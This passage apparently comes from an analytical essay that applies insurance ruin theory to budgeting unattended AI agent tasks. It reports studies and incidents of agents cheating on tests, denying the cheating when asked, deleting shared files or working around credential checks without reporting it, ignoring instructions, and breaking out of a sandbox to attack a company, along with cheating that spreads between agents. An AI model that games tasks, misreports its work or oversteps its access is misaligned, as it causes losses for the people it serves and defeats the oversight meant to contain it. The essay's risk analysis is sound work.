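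A prior with a = 2 and b = 20,000 has an average rate of one in 10,000 and a 9% chance that the true rate is above one in 5,000. We average the exact ruin formula for exponential losses over this prior, counting ruin as certain wherever expected losses exceed contributions. At a 1% tolerance with a $500,000 reserve, the budget is 14,400 tasks a year, compared with 41,200 if the firm knew the rate was one in 10,000. Even an unlimited reserve would raise the budget only to about 15,100.

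Now suppose the firm completes 20,000 tasks with one incident. The new distribution has a = 3 and b = 40,000, so the average rate falls to one in 13,300 and the budget rises to 22,700, assuming the reserve is still $500,000. Other records would have led to these budgets:

| Record after 20,000 tasks | Average estimated rate | Tasks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tasks | 1 in 10,000 | 14,400 |
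| No incidents | 1 in 20,000 | 28,800 |
| 1 incident | 1 in 13,300 | 22,700 |
| 2 incidents | 1 in 10,000 | 19,000 |
| 4 incidents | 1 in 6,700 | 14,600 |

If the firm sees two incidents, exactly as many as it expected, the budget rises by almost a third because much higher rates have become less plausible. If it sees four, the budget stays roughly the same because the estimated rate is higher but the firm is more certain of it.

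These are lifetime budgets, and a firm that is certain to review its rate each year can set larger ones. The prior is also a judgement, and with so little data it strongly influences the result. One safeguard is to express the prior as a number of imaginary tasks. A manager who would never claim to have watched 200,000 tasks shouldn't use a prior equivalent to having watched that many.

### When the model changes

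Updating works only while the error rate stays the same, and a new model or wider permissions can change it. After such a change, the firm can multiply a and b by the same fraction, which preserves the average rate but widens the uncertainty. Returning to the prior would discard any evidence that still applies.

After one incident in 20,000 tasks, halving both numbers gives a = 1.5 and b = 20,000. The firm's best estimate is still one incident in 13,300 tasks, but its budget drops from 22,700 tasks to 16,900. A firm should therefore expect to give its agents less freedom for a while after an upgrade, even if it has good reason to think the new model is at least as good.

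Frequent model upgrades limit how much the firm can learn about its incident rate. If it runs 25,000 tasks a year and changes models every three months, each version completes 6,250 tasks. By the rule of three, a clean record over that many tasks supports a rate of at most one in 2,100, which allows a budget of 8,500 tasks. Trout and colleagues see the same problem for insurers, whose actuarial models will lag behind such fast-changing technology. They suggest using performance test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" that is available before any claims arrive.

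### Do longer tasks carry proportionally more risk?

The most detailed evidence on how agents' reliability changes with task length comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR times how long people take to complete each test task, then finds an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results could be explained by an agent having a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% time horizon as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time would complete a two-hour task a quarter of the time. This would happen if a task consisted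 of many steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Under this model, the horizon for 80% success should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. If its shape parameter is below 1, the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The parameter was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. But the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than the logistic curve METR uses, so the data cannot show which is right. Ord noted that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under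 the logistic.

The decline in the failure rate over time might not be real either. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 90% chance. The agent would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. If every task had a 50% chance of failure per hour, it would complete only 25% of two-hour tasks. The chance of failure therefore appears to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's cannot rule out even a risk that rises during each task.

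Zhao also ran a direct test on arithmetic chains in which every step could be checked. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. The failure rate on identical work rose from 13% to 28%. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, according to a follow-up experiment. Larger agents doing office work may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to estimate the risk of a long task by adding up the risks of short ones.

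METR's current figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, this tenfold yearly increase in task length means the chance of failure per hour of work falls tenfold each year. But a firm that gives its agents tasks ten times as long has the same failure rate per task as before.

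A firm cannot rely on any of these curves for rates near one in 10,000. With a half-life of 40 hours, Ord's constant rate implies that an agent fails that rarely only on tasks that take a person 21 seconds or less. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 lowers that limit to less than a tenth of a second, which is too short for any real task and shows how far the curve has been extended beyond the data. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart where failures are about one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. A firm learns more by counting incidents separately for short and long tasks. Until it has those counts, it might assume that the incident rate rises at least in proportion to task length, so that doubling the length of its tasks halves the budget.

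### A failed task need not cause damage

METR's curves measure whether the agent finished the job, and most failures do little harm. Code that fails its tests, for example, wastes some computing time. An agent could fail 5% of its tasks and still have an incident rate of one in 10,000 tasks if only one failure in 500 does damage.

Damage can also come from tasks that count as successful by a simple measure of completion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

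A firm cannot assume that its incident rate will fall as its agents' success rate rises, because an agent that gives up less often may complete more tasks and also cause more incidents. The PocketOS agent would have failed its task harmlessly if it had stopped at the credential mismatch, but it worked around the mismatch and did damage. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

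### What tests of misbehaviour can supply

Tests of how often agents cheat come closer to what the firm wants to know. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it takes a shortcut that fools the scoring, defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. The published rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios:

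| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test's cheating rates can't be applied directly to the firm's 40,800 tasks a year, because the scenarios contain opportunities to cheat that most real tasks lack. Doing so would give 326 tasks with cheating even at the lowest rate, while the firm can afford about four incidents. An incident happens only if a task offers an opportunity to cheat, the agent takes it and the result costs money. If 1% of a firm's tasks offer an opportunity and one cheat in ten does damage, a cheating rate of 0.8% produces one incident in 125,000 tasks, and a rate of 62.8% produces one in 1,600. The test measured only the cheating rate, and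 the other two figures are guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of ten.

The cheating rate depends heavily on the test. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of its "ability", and it used a chess program in all 20 runs. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own thinking, it used one in none of five runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 45% (at 95% confidence). Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Stricter instructions lowered the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of them cheat more. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark.

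The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models and found cheating rates from zero to 13.9%, with more cheating on longer tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that in another test, METR saw Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, attempt to cheat about 80% of the time. Clearly, far less than 80% of that model's everyday work ends in damage.

Small samples add to the difficulty. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but not how it would behave in a different one. Twenty-five scenarios cover only a small part of what a firm might ask its agents to do.

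A firm cannot get a reliable count of damaging incidents by asking its agents. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The count has to come from system logs, account reconciliations and complaints.

The tests are still useful for comparing models. A gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8% probably reflects a real difference in behaviour, so a firm has good reason to prefer one model to another or to start with a more cautious prior. The firm can learn more by testing its current model and any proposed replacement in scenarios built around its own roles, using copies of its systems and dummy credentials. If cheating is twice as common with the new model, the firm can raise its estimated incident rate and cut the budget before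 giving the new model access to real systems.

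## What happens when many agents fail at once?

If incidents arrive in batches of five on average, the firm with $500,000 can allow far fewer unattended tasks, even though its agents make no more errors in total. Under Lundberg's inequality, its budget falls from 40,800 tasks a year for independent incidents to about 3,900 for these batches. The exact formula for exponential losses gives a smaller drop, from 41,200 to 15,600.

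The earlier budgets assume that incidents are independent, which is reasonable if they have separate causes. Agents that run the same model with the same prompts, tools and credentials will often fail for a common reason. The chance of an incident on a randomly chosen task may still be one in 10,000, but once one incident has occurred, others are much more likely. Expected losses and the break-even volume of 50,000 tasks stay the same, but there is a danger that several losses will arrive before new contributions can replace the money.

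Incidents can cluster in at least three ways. A shared fault, such as a bad model update or a misconfigured tool, can affect every agent at once. Trout and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it a week later. A single agent can also repeat the same error until somebody notices, as in the earlier example of duplicate payments. Finally, bad behaviour can spread if agents read and copy each other's work.

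### Losses that arrive in batches

Suppose each incident has probability 1/K of being the last in its batch. The number of incidents in a batch then follows a geometric distribution with mean K. This distribution describes repeated errors well if staff have the same chance of noticing each one. With K = 5, a fifth of batches contain a single incident, and about 4% contain 15 or more.

For one exponential loss, the moment generating function m(r) is 1/(1 − μr), as before. For a whole batch it is

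Σ (1/K)(1 − 1/K)^(n−1) m(r)ⁿ = m(r)/(K − (K − 1)m(r)) = 1/(1 − Kμr), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

This is the function for a single exponential loss with mean Kμ, so the firm can treat each batch as one exponential loss that is K times as large on average. If the total number of incidents is unchanged, batches arrive K times less often than single incidents would, and the safety loading θ stays the same. Putting Kμ in place of μ in the earlier formula gives

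ψ(u) = (1/(1 + θ)) e^(−Ru), where R = θ/(Kμ(1 + θ))

Minkova (2004), in *The Pólya-Aeppli Process and Ruin Problems*, derived the same result by a different route. Batches divide the adjustment coefficient by K, so the firm needs K times the reserve to run the same number of tasks at the same tolerance. The effect on the running example, at a 1% tolerance, is as follows:

| Mean batch size K | Reserve needed for 40,000 tasks a year | Tasks a year on $500,000 (Lundberg's inequality) | Tasks a year on $500,000 (exact) |
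|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.44 million | 40,800 | 41,200 |
| 2 | $0.88 million | 31,600 | 33,200 |
| 3 | $1.3 million | 22,400 | 26,200 |
| 5 | $2.2 million | 3,900 | 15,600 |
| 10 | $4.4 million | none | 4,800 |

The exact figures are more reliable here because, at K = 5, the reserve covers only five average batches. Even so, a firm that ignored the batches and ran 40,000 tasks a year would have a 29% chance of ruin instead of the 0.54% it expected.

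Minkova also considers a firm that has just had an incident. If it has $500,000 left after paying for it, its chance of ruin at 40,000 tasks a year is 35%, because more incidents from the same batch may follow.

The budget depends on how much batch sizes vary as well as on their mean. If every batch contained exactly five independent losses, the firm could run about 28,000 tasks a year. But if a shared fault costs five agents the same amount each, the budget falls back to 15,600, because the total is five times one exponential loss. The effect has the same direction for light-tailed losses in general. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) studies liability for a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, where one claim can lead to others. It proves that for light-tailed losses R never rises as follow-on claims become more common.

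### Clean records become weaker evidence

Incident-free years are also more common when incidents come in batches. At 40,000 tasks a year and an average of one incident per 10,000 tasks, the chance of an incident-free year is less than 2% if incidents are independent, but 45% if they come in batches of five. A manager could easily read such a year as a sign that the agents are safer than expected.

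The same problem affects the rule of three. Agents with a true incident rate of one in 10,000 would complete 30,000 tasks without an incident 5% of the time if incidents were independent, but 55% of the time if they came in batches of five. With such batches, the firm would need 150,000 clean tasks to reach the same confidence.

Yearly incident counts that vary widely are a warning sign that incidents are happening in batches. If incidents are independent, the variance of the yearly count equals its mean. If they arrive in batches whose sizes follow a geometric distribution with a mean of five, the variance is nine times the mean. Few firms will have enough incidents to measure this, so recording the cause of each incident and grouping those that share one is more practical. A firm that logs 50 duplicate payments with the same cause as 50 small, independent incidents will calculate a budget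 that is much too large.

### What faster detection is worth

For repeated errors, K depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a fault begins once in 50,000 tasks, causes one incident immediately, and causes another every six hours on average until somebody stops it. If the time to notice it is exponential with mean D days, the number of incidents per fault is geometric with mean

K = 1 + 4D

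With a mean detection time of one day, K is 5 and the overall rate is one incident per 10,000 tasks, as before. Other detection times give these exact budgets at a 1% tolerance, if we treat each batch as arriving all at once:

| Mean time to notice | Incidents per fault | Expected loss per task | Tasks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 9 | $3.60 | 3,200 |
| 1 day | 5 | $2.00 | 15,600 |
| 12 hours | 3 | $1.20 | 43,700 |
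| 6 hours | 2 | $0.80 | 83,000 |
| 1 hour | 1.2 | $0.47 | 170,000 |

Halving the detection time from a day to 12 hours nearly triples the budget, whereas doubling the reserve to $1 million would raise it only to 29,600 tasks. Faster detection helps so much because it reduces the number of incidents and makes the remaining ones less clustered.

Silent failures are hard to detect. Trout and colleagues point out that a faulty agent often keeps producing plausible but wrong outputs and appears healthy, rather than crashing. An alarm that responds only to crashes would miss those faults. A firm is more likely to catch them by reconciling accounts or watching for unusual patterns in its agents' behavior.

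Task volume can matter here too, depending on how staff find faults. If they have a one-in-five chance of noticing each incident, K is 5 however busy the agents are. But if they find faults only at a daily check, a shared fault does more damage in a larger operation. A fault that causes four further incidents before the check in an operation running 40,000 tasks a year will cause about 40 in one running 400,000.

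The earlier result, that the required reserve doesn't depend on the number of tasks if a firm contributes $2.50 for each one, no longer holds. With the overall incident rate unchanged, the tenfold increase in work raises the reserve needed for a 1% ruin tolerance from $2.2 million to about $18 million. A firm that gives its agents ten times as much work should therefore check for shared faults about ten times as often, or have software stop the agents after a set number of similar errors.

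### Risk that averaging cannot remove

With independent agents, the average loss per agent becomes more predictable as a firm adds agents. A shared fault sets a limit to this. Let q be the chance of a shared fault in a given year. In an ordinary year, one agent's losses have mean m₀ and variance v₀, and in a year with the fault they have mean m₁ and variance v₁. If agents are otherwise independent, the variance of the average loss over N agents is

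((1 − q)v₀ + qv₁)/N + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

As N grows, the part divided by N shrinks toward zero and the rest stays the same. Xu and colleagues cite this limit as a reason insurers cannot rely on diversification alone when a model update can affect many customers.

Suppose the firm spreads 25,000 tasks a year over 100 agents, each with an expected annual loss of $500. Each year there is a 2% chance that a bad update affects every agent, in which case losses average $10,000 per agent. In other years, ordinary incidents cost an average of $306 per agent, which keeps the overall mean at $500. Independent variation gives the average loss per agent a standard deviation of $447, which would fall to $45 with 10,000 such agents. The shared fault contributes a standard deviation of $1,357 in both cases.

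The reserve has to cover the total, and for 100 agents the bad update costs about $1 million. A bad update in the first year would almost certainly ruin the firm, so the 2% chance of one already exceeds the 1% tolerance. The firm would need about seven years of ordinary surpluses to reach even $1 million, and the chance of a bad update before then is about 14%.

### Incidents that trigger other incidents

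A Hawkes process describes events that make further events more likely. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. The incident rate at time t is

λ(t) = a + Σ h(t − Tᵢ), summed over past incidents at times Tᵢ

Here a is the rate at which incidents arise on their own, h is the temporary increase in that rate that each incident causes, and η is the average number of further incidents that one incident triggers directly. Those incidents trigger others in turn, so the mean size of a whole cluster is 1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1 − η) if η is below 1. The mean is 2 when η is 0.5, 5 when η is 0.8, and 10 when η is 0.9. If η is 1 or more, clusters have no finite average size, and the firm must rely on somebody stopping the agents.

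*Exact asymptotics of ruin probabilities with linear Hawkes arrivals* (Palmowski, Pojer and Thonhauser, 2023) compares this process with one in which all the losses in a cluster arrive at once. Bringing losses forward can only make ruin more likely, because the firm has received fewer contributions by the time it pays for them. This batch model therefore gives an upper limit on the probability of ruin. For light-tailed losses, the paper also shows that both processes have the same adjustment coefficient. Spreading a cluster over days or weeks lowers the risk somewhat, but it doesn't change how quickly the risk falls as the reserve grows.

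Hawkes clusters vary more in size than geometric batches. When both have a mean of five incidents, the standard deviation is 10 for Hawkes clusters and 4.5 for geometric batches. If we treat each cluster as a batch, the firm's budget drops from 15,600 tasks a year with geometric batches to about 3,000. A firm therefore needs to know more than its average cluster size to set a budget.

Clustering matters less when damages are heavy-tailed. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Processes with Non-Stationary Arrivals and Subexponential Claims* (Zhu, 2013) proves that the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula, with the overall incident rate, still holds for Hawkes arrivals. An unusually large number of incidents is exponentially unlikely, so a single huge loss remains the main cause of ruin when the reserve is large enough. Palmowski and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

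Clusters still affect the budget when the reserve is only $500,000. In geometric batches with a mean of five, an incident has an average of eight other incidents in its batch, because larger batches contain more of the incidents. At $20,000 each, these eight use up $160,000 of the reserve. Subtracting this lowers the budget for a tail index of 1.5 from 3,300 tasks to roughly 2,800, a modest reduction because the budget was already so small.

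### Do agents copy each other's bad behaviour?

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads between agents, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. About four-fifths of the agents ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass. Its instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs. If it couldn't complete the task, it was supposed to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

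When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Once a cheat appeared there labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop others from copying it. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

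Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

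Whether the habit carried over depended on what the agents remembered. In one experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Starting new sessions may therefore be an easy way to limit the spread.

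These experiments undermine the assumption that each agent's behaviour is independent of what the others have done. A firm that estimates its incident rate by testing agents one at a time could get a figure that is much too low for agents that share a workspace. The experiments can't be used to estimate K or η for a firm's damaging incidents, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, most of the experiments started from a planted cheat, and no cheat cost anyone money.

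### How far do several models restore independence?

According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together provide the models for over 80% of deployments. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing services on which agents run. This concentration matters most to insurers, who may receive many claims at once. A firm that runs all its agents on one model is fully exposed to that model's faults, whatever the provider's market share. Concentration can still hurt the firm indirectly, because a fault that disrupts its work may also disrupt its suppliers and occupy the specialists it would call for help.

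According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a backup with a different provider. The backup protects them if a model becomes unavailable, but not if the model is running normally and paying the wrong people, because there is no outage to trigger the switch. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, add that a second provider reduces dependence only if its capacity is real, so a contract with a provider that could not take over the work is of little use.

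Dividing everyday work between models limits the damage one faulty model can do. Suppose K is 5 because each shared fault causes four further incidents. If all four come from the model, splitting the work evenly between two models reduces the further incidents to two, so K falls to 3 and the exact budget rises from 15,600 tasks to 26,200. If only two of the four come from the model and the others come from shared tools or credentials, K falls to 4 and the budget rises to about 20,400. In that case, even an unlimited number of models could not raise the budget above 26,200.

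Splitting the work across more models also makes faults more frequent, because each model can fail. In the earlier example, a firm with 100 agents had a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. With two models, it has about a 4% chance of a $500,000 loss, which is still as large as its reserve and would ruin it roughly four times in ten. With four models, each bad update costs about $250,000, which the firm can nearly always survive. Diversification does little to reduce this firm's risk of ruin until each model's share of the damage is well below the reserve.

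All these figures depend on the assumption that different models fail independently, which is doubtful. Trout and colleagues list weaknesses that could affect every provider at once, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models) and flaws in the common protocols that connect agents to tools. So far, such attacks have been limited to research demonstrations and have not caused major losses.

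Vaid's results on different models are more encouraging. An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. Still, a firm can't assume that one provider's models will always resist cheats that another provider's models copy, because Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

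Neither Trout and colleagues nor Leung and colleagues measure how often two models make the same costly error. A firm can roughly estimate this by running both models through the same test scenarios. If each model fails in 2% of the scenarios and the failures are independent, both should fail in only 0.04%. If both fail in 1%, each model fails in half of the scenarios where the other fails, and the second model provides much less protection than calculated above.

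## Can limits on single actions keep losses within the reserve?

Limits on single actions can keep losses within the reserve if they are small compared with the reserve and cover everything an incident could cost. If no incident can cost more than $50,000, the firm with the $500,000 reserve can allow about 39,400 unattended tasks a year, whatever the shape of its loss distribution. If the limit is $500,000, that figure drops to 2,300. Limits are useful because a firm can rarely measure the tail of its losses but has some control over how much damage its agents can do.

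### A budget from a cap and a mean

Suppose no incident can cost more than M, the loss cap, and the average incident costs μ. The curve e^(rx) bends upwards, so between x = 0 and x = M it lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

e^(rx) ≤ 1 + (x/M)(e^(rM) − 1)

Averaging both sides over all possible losses gives m(r) − 1 ≤ (μ/M)(e^(rM) − 1). Putting this into the general budget formula, λ ≤ cr/(m(r) − 1), gives a budget that holds for every loss distribution with that cap and that mean:

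λ ≤ (c/μ) × rM/(e^(rM) − 1)

The first factor, c/μ, is the break-even number of incidents, which is five a year for this firm. The second factor is the share of that number the firm can use. Since r = ln(1/ε)/u, that share depends only on the tolerance and the ratio of the cap to the reserve.

The worst case is an all-or-nothing distribution. With a $100,000 cap and a $20,000 mean, it is one in which a fifth of incidents cost the full $100,000 and the rest cost nothing. Most real losses are less extreme, so a firm that knew its distribution could usually allow more. The last column below applies the general formula to the very heavy-tailed Lomax losses used earlier (α = 1.5), with every loss above the cap reduced to the cap:

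| Loss cap | Share of reserve | Tasks a year, any distribution with a $20,000 mean | Tasks a year, capped Lomax losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10% | 39,400 | 73,400 |
| $100,000 | 20% | 30,500 | 56,200 |
| $250,000 | 50% | 12,800 | 36,200 |
| $500,000 | 100% | 2,300 | 15,600 |
| None | – | none | 3,300 |

Some figures in the last column exceed the old break-even volume of 50,000 tasks because the cap also lowers the average loss. A $100,000 cap cuts it from $20,000 to about $14,000.

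A cap equal to the whole reserve would still help a firm that was sure its losses followed this Lomax distribution. But the firm can't establish that from loss data, and without that certainty it can allow only 2,300 tasks. In practice, a cap is worth relying on only if it is well below the reserve, perhaps a fifth of it or less.

If the firm also doesn't know its mean loss, it can assume that every incident costs the full cap, which replaces μ with M in the formula. On that assumption, a $25,000 cap still allows 35,600 tasks, while a $100,000 cap allows only 6,100. A new deployment with no loss history can therefore have a usable budget if its caps are tight, but it still needs an estimate of the incident rate.

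A simpler version of this calculation uses a lower bound on the adjustment coefficient. For claims with an upper limit M, Fang's lecture notes, *MTH5126 Statistics for Insurance*, give R > ln(1 + θ)/M. Setting this bound equal to r gives a usable share of ε^(M/u). With a 1% tolerance and a cap of a fifth of the reserve, the share is 0.01^0.2, or about 40% of break-even. The resulting limit of 19,900 tasks is stricter than necessary.

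### Several large losses instead of one

A cap changes how a firm with heavy-tailed losses is ruined. Janssen and Zwart (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Fuk–Nagaev Inequalities*, studied an insurer with power-law claims whose reinsurer takes over any claim larger than a fraction h of the starting reserve. When the reserve is large, ruin takes 1/h large claims, rounded up. With a limit of 40% of the reserve, that means three. (The result excludes fractions for which 1/h is a whole number, where the count is harder to settle.)

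If the cap on each loss is a fixed fraction of the reserve, the probability of ruin falls much faster as the reserve grows. With α = 1.5 and no cap, doubling a large reserve divides the probability by only 1.4. With a cap at 40% of the reserve, doubling both divides it by 2.8. With a cap at 15%, ruin takes seven large losses, and doubling both divides the probability by about 11. If the cap is above the reserve, doubling both still divides the probability by only 1.4, because a single loss can cause ruin.

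If the firm instead fixes the cap in dollars while its reserve grows, each loss is bounded, so the adjustment coefficient R exists again and Lundberg's inequality applies. However, R may be very small if the cap is high.

### Which caps can a firm enforce?

M is a limit on the total cost of an incident, and an incident may consist of many actions. The duplicate payments in the earlier example were $200 each, so a $200 limit per payment would not have reduced the $240,000 weekend loss. A limit of $5,000 a day on the whole account would have held the loss to $20,000 across the four calendar days from Friday evening to Monday morning.

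The bank or payment provider should enforce such a limit, because an agent can ignore an instruction, as Replit's did.

For databases, the nearest thing to a spending limit is a tested backup. The firm then has to redo only the work since the last good copy, instead of rebuilding everything. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for restoring something exactly:

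- Somebody or something recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for recovery can write that state back without needing another person's permission.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

PocketOS failed the second condition, because only its hosting provider could restore the copies.

Even a successful restore can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, in 48 trials. Restoring a snapshot recovered the original text but also erased any edits a colleague had made after the agent's. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in different paragraphs, but left a conflict for someone to resolve when they overlapped. Waghmare and Sufi had also labelled an undo command for Git, a system that tracks versions of code, as exact, but it failed to restore a merge in progress. A firm should therefore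 rehearse recovery on a copy of a live system that includes changes made after the agent's, before using the result to set M.

Permissions limit damage by making some actions impossible. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete a table. As the PocketOS deletion showed, the limit has to cover any credentials the agent can find as well as the ones it was given.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how common such limits are. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests by an agent to use a tool), 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Half of the calls were in software engineering. Anthropic's own model classified each call from that call alone and could not always distinguish simulated actions from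 real ones.

Irreversible actions can be a small share of calls and still be numerous over a year. If a task takes 50 calls, then 40,000 tasks involve 2 million calls, and 0.8% of those is 16,000 irreversible actions, or about 64 every working day. Having a person review them all would be a lot of work. The firm could more easily remove the irreversible tools that a role seldom needs.

Many of the tools available to agents take actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use through a common protocol and put 115 of them in the least reversible of five classes. That is 21.5% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 that change anything. The ratings are drafts. When one author reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, only 75 ratings stayed the same, and 67 of the other 73 moved to a less reversible class, so the true share may be higher.

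### Losses that escape the cap

A backup can restore a customer list that an agent has deleted, but it can't help if the agent has emailed the list to a stranger. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a security design for agents in which the system saves a snapshot before any destructive action. It acknowledges that sent emails, published messages and requests to outside services may be impossible to undo, and it recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

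Payment limits also fail to cap legal commitments. A $5,000 payment limit does not stop an agent from agreeing to a $500,000 contract, because no money leaves the account when it agrees. Air Canada's chatbot created an obligation without making any payment. For such roles, the firm has no credible M unless the agent only drafts the contract or message and a person sends it.

Even a small gap in the cap can greatly increase the risk of ruin. Suppose the $50,000 cap works for 999 incidents in 1,000, but the remaining one costs $1 million. At 39,400 tasks a year, the firm gains about $21,000 a year on average, so its surplus takes more than 23 years to reach $1 million. The chance of a $1 million incident before then is about 9%, nine times the firm's tolerance. The firm could easily operate for years without seeing the cap fail.

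Some controls can narrow the gap for leaked data. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded runs from two public benchmarks to test a rule that requires approval for anything an agent sends out after it has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In all 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the rule would have stopped that action for approval. A simpler rule that requires approval for any write would have stopped it in 18. The first rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs. All 11 extra catches came from treating web page visits as possible leaks. The runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the test doesn't show what a person would have decided when asked for approval.

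### Pricing actions against a safe default

A fixed cap treats all actions below it the same, while the budget scheme in Chen's two papers prices each action separately. One paper develops the theory and the other tests a working version.

An action's price is measured relative to a safe default, the least committing action that serves the same purpose. The safe default for sending an email is saving a draft, and for deleting a table it is recording the proposed deletion. The contract fixes these pairs in advance so that nobody can choose a convenient comparison after seeing the price.

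The price, or toll, is

toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

where ρ converts an uncertain loss into a single number. Both losses include everything that follows, with the agent assumed to behave in the same way afterwards. If the difference is negative, the toll is zero, so an agent can't earn extra budget by doing something that reduces risk.

Chen's standard choice for ρ is (1/γ) ln E[e^(γL)], where L is the loss and γ sets the weight on large losses. This is essentially the exponential formula that Gerber used for premiums. If γ equals the firm's r, 0.00000921 per dollar, and the safe default costs nothing, an action with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss has an expected loss of $10 and a toll of about $16. Raising the possible loss to $500,000 raises the expected loss to $50 and the toll to about $1,070. For heavy-tailed losses without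 a cap, the toll would be infinite, so this method also needs a believable M.

The software that controls the agent handles each action in three steps:

1. It identifies the action and its safe default, then calculates a deliberately high estimate of the toll.
2. If the remaining budget covers the estimate, it deducts that amount and issues a signed permission for that action. Otherwise, it substitutes the safe default or sends the request to a person.
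3. Just before execution, it checks that the relevant data have not changed. If they have, the permission is invalid and the action needs a new price.

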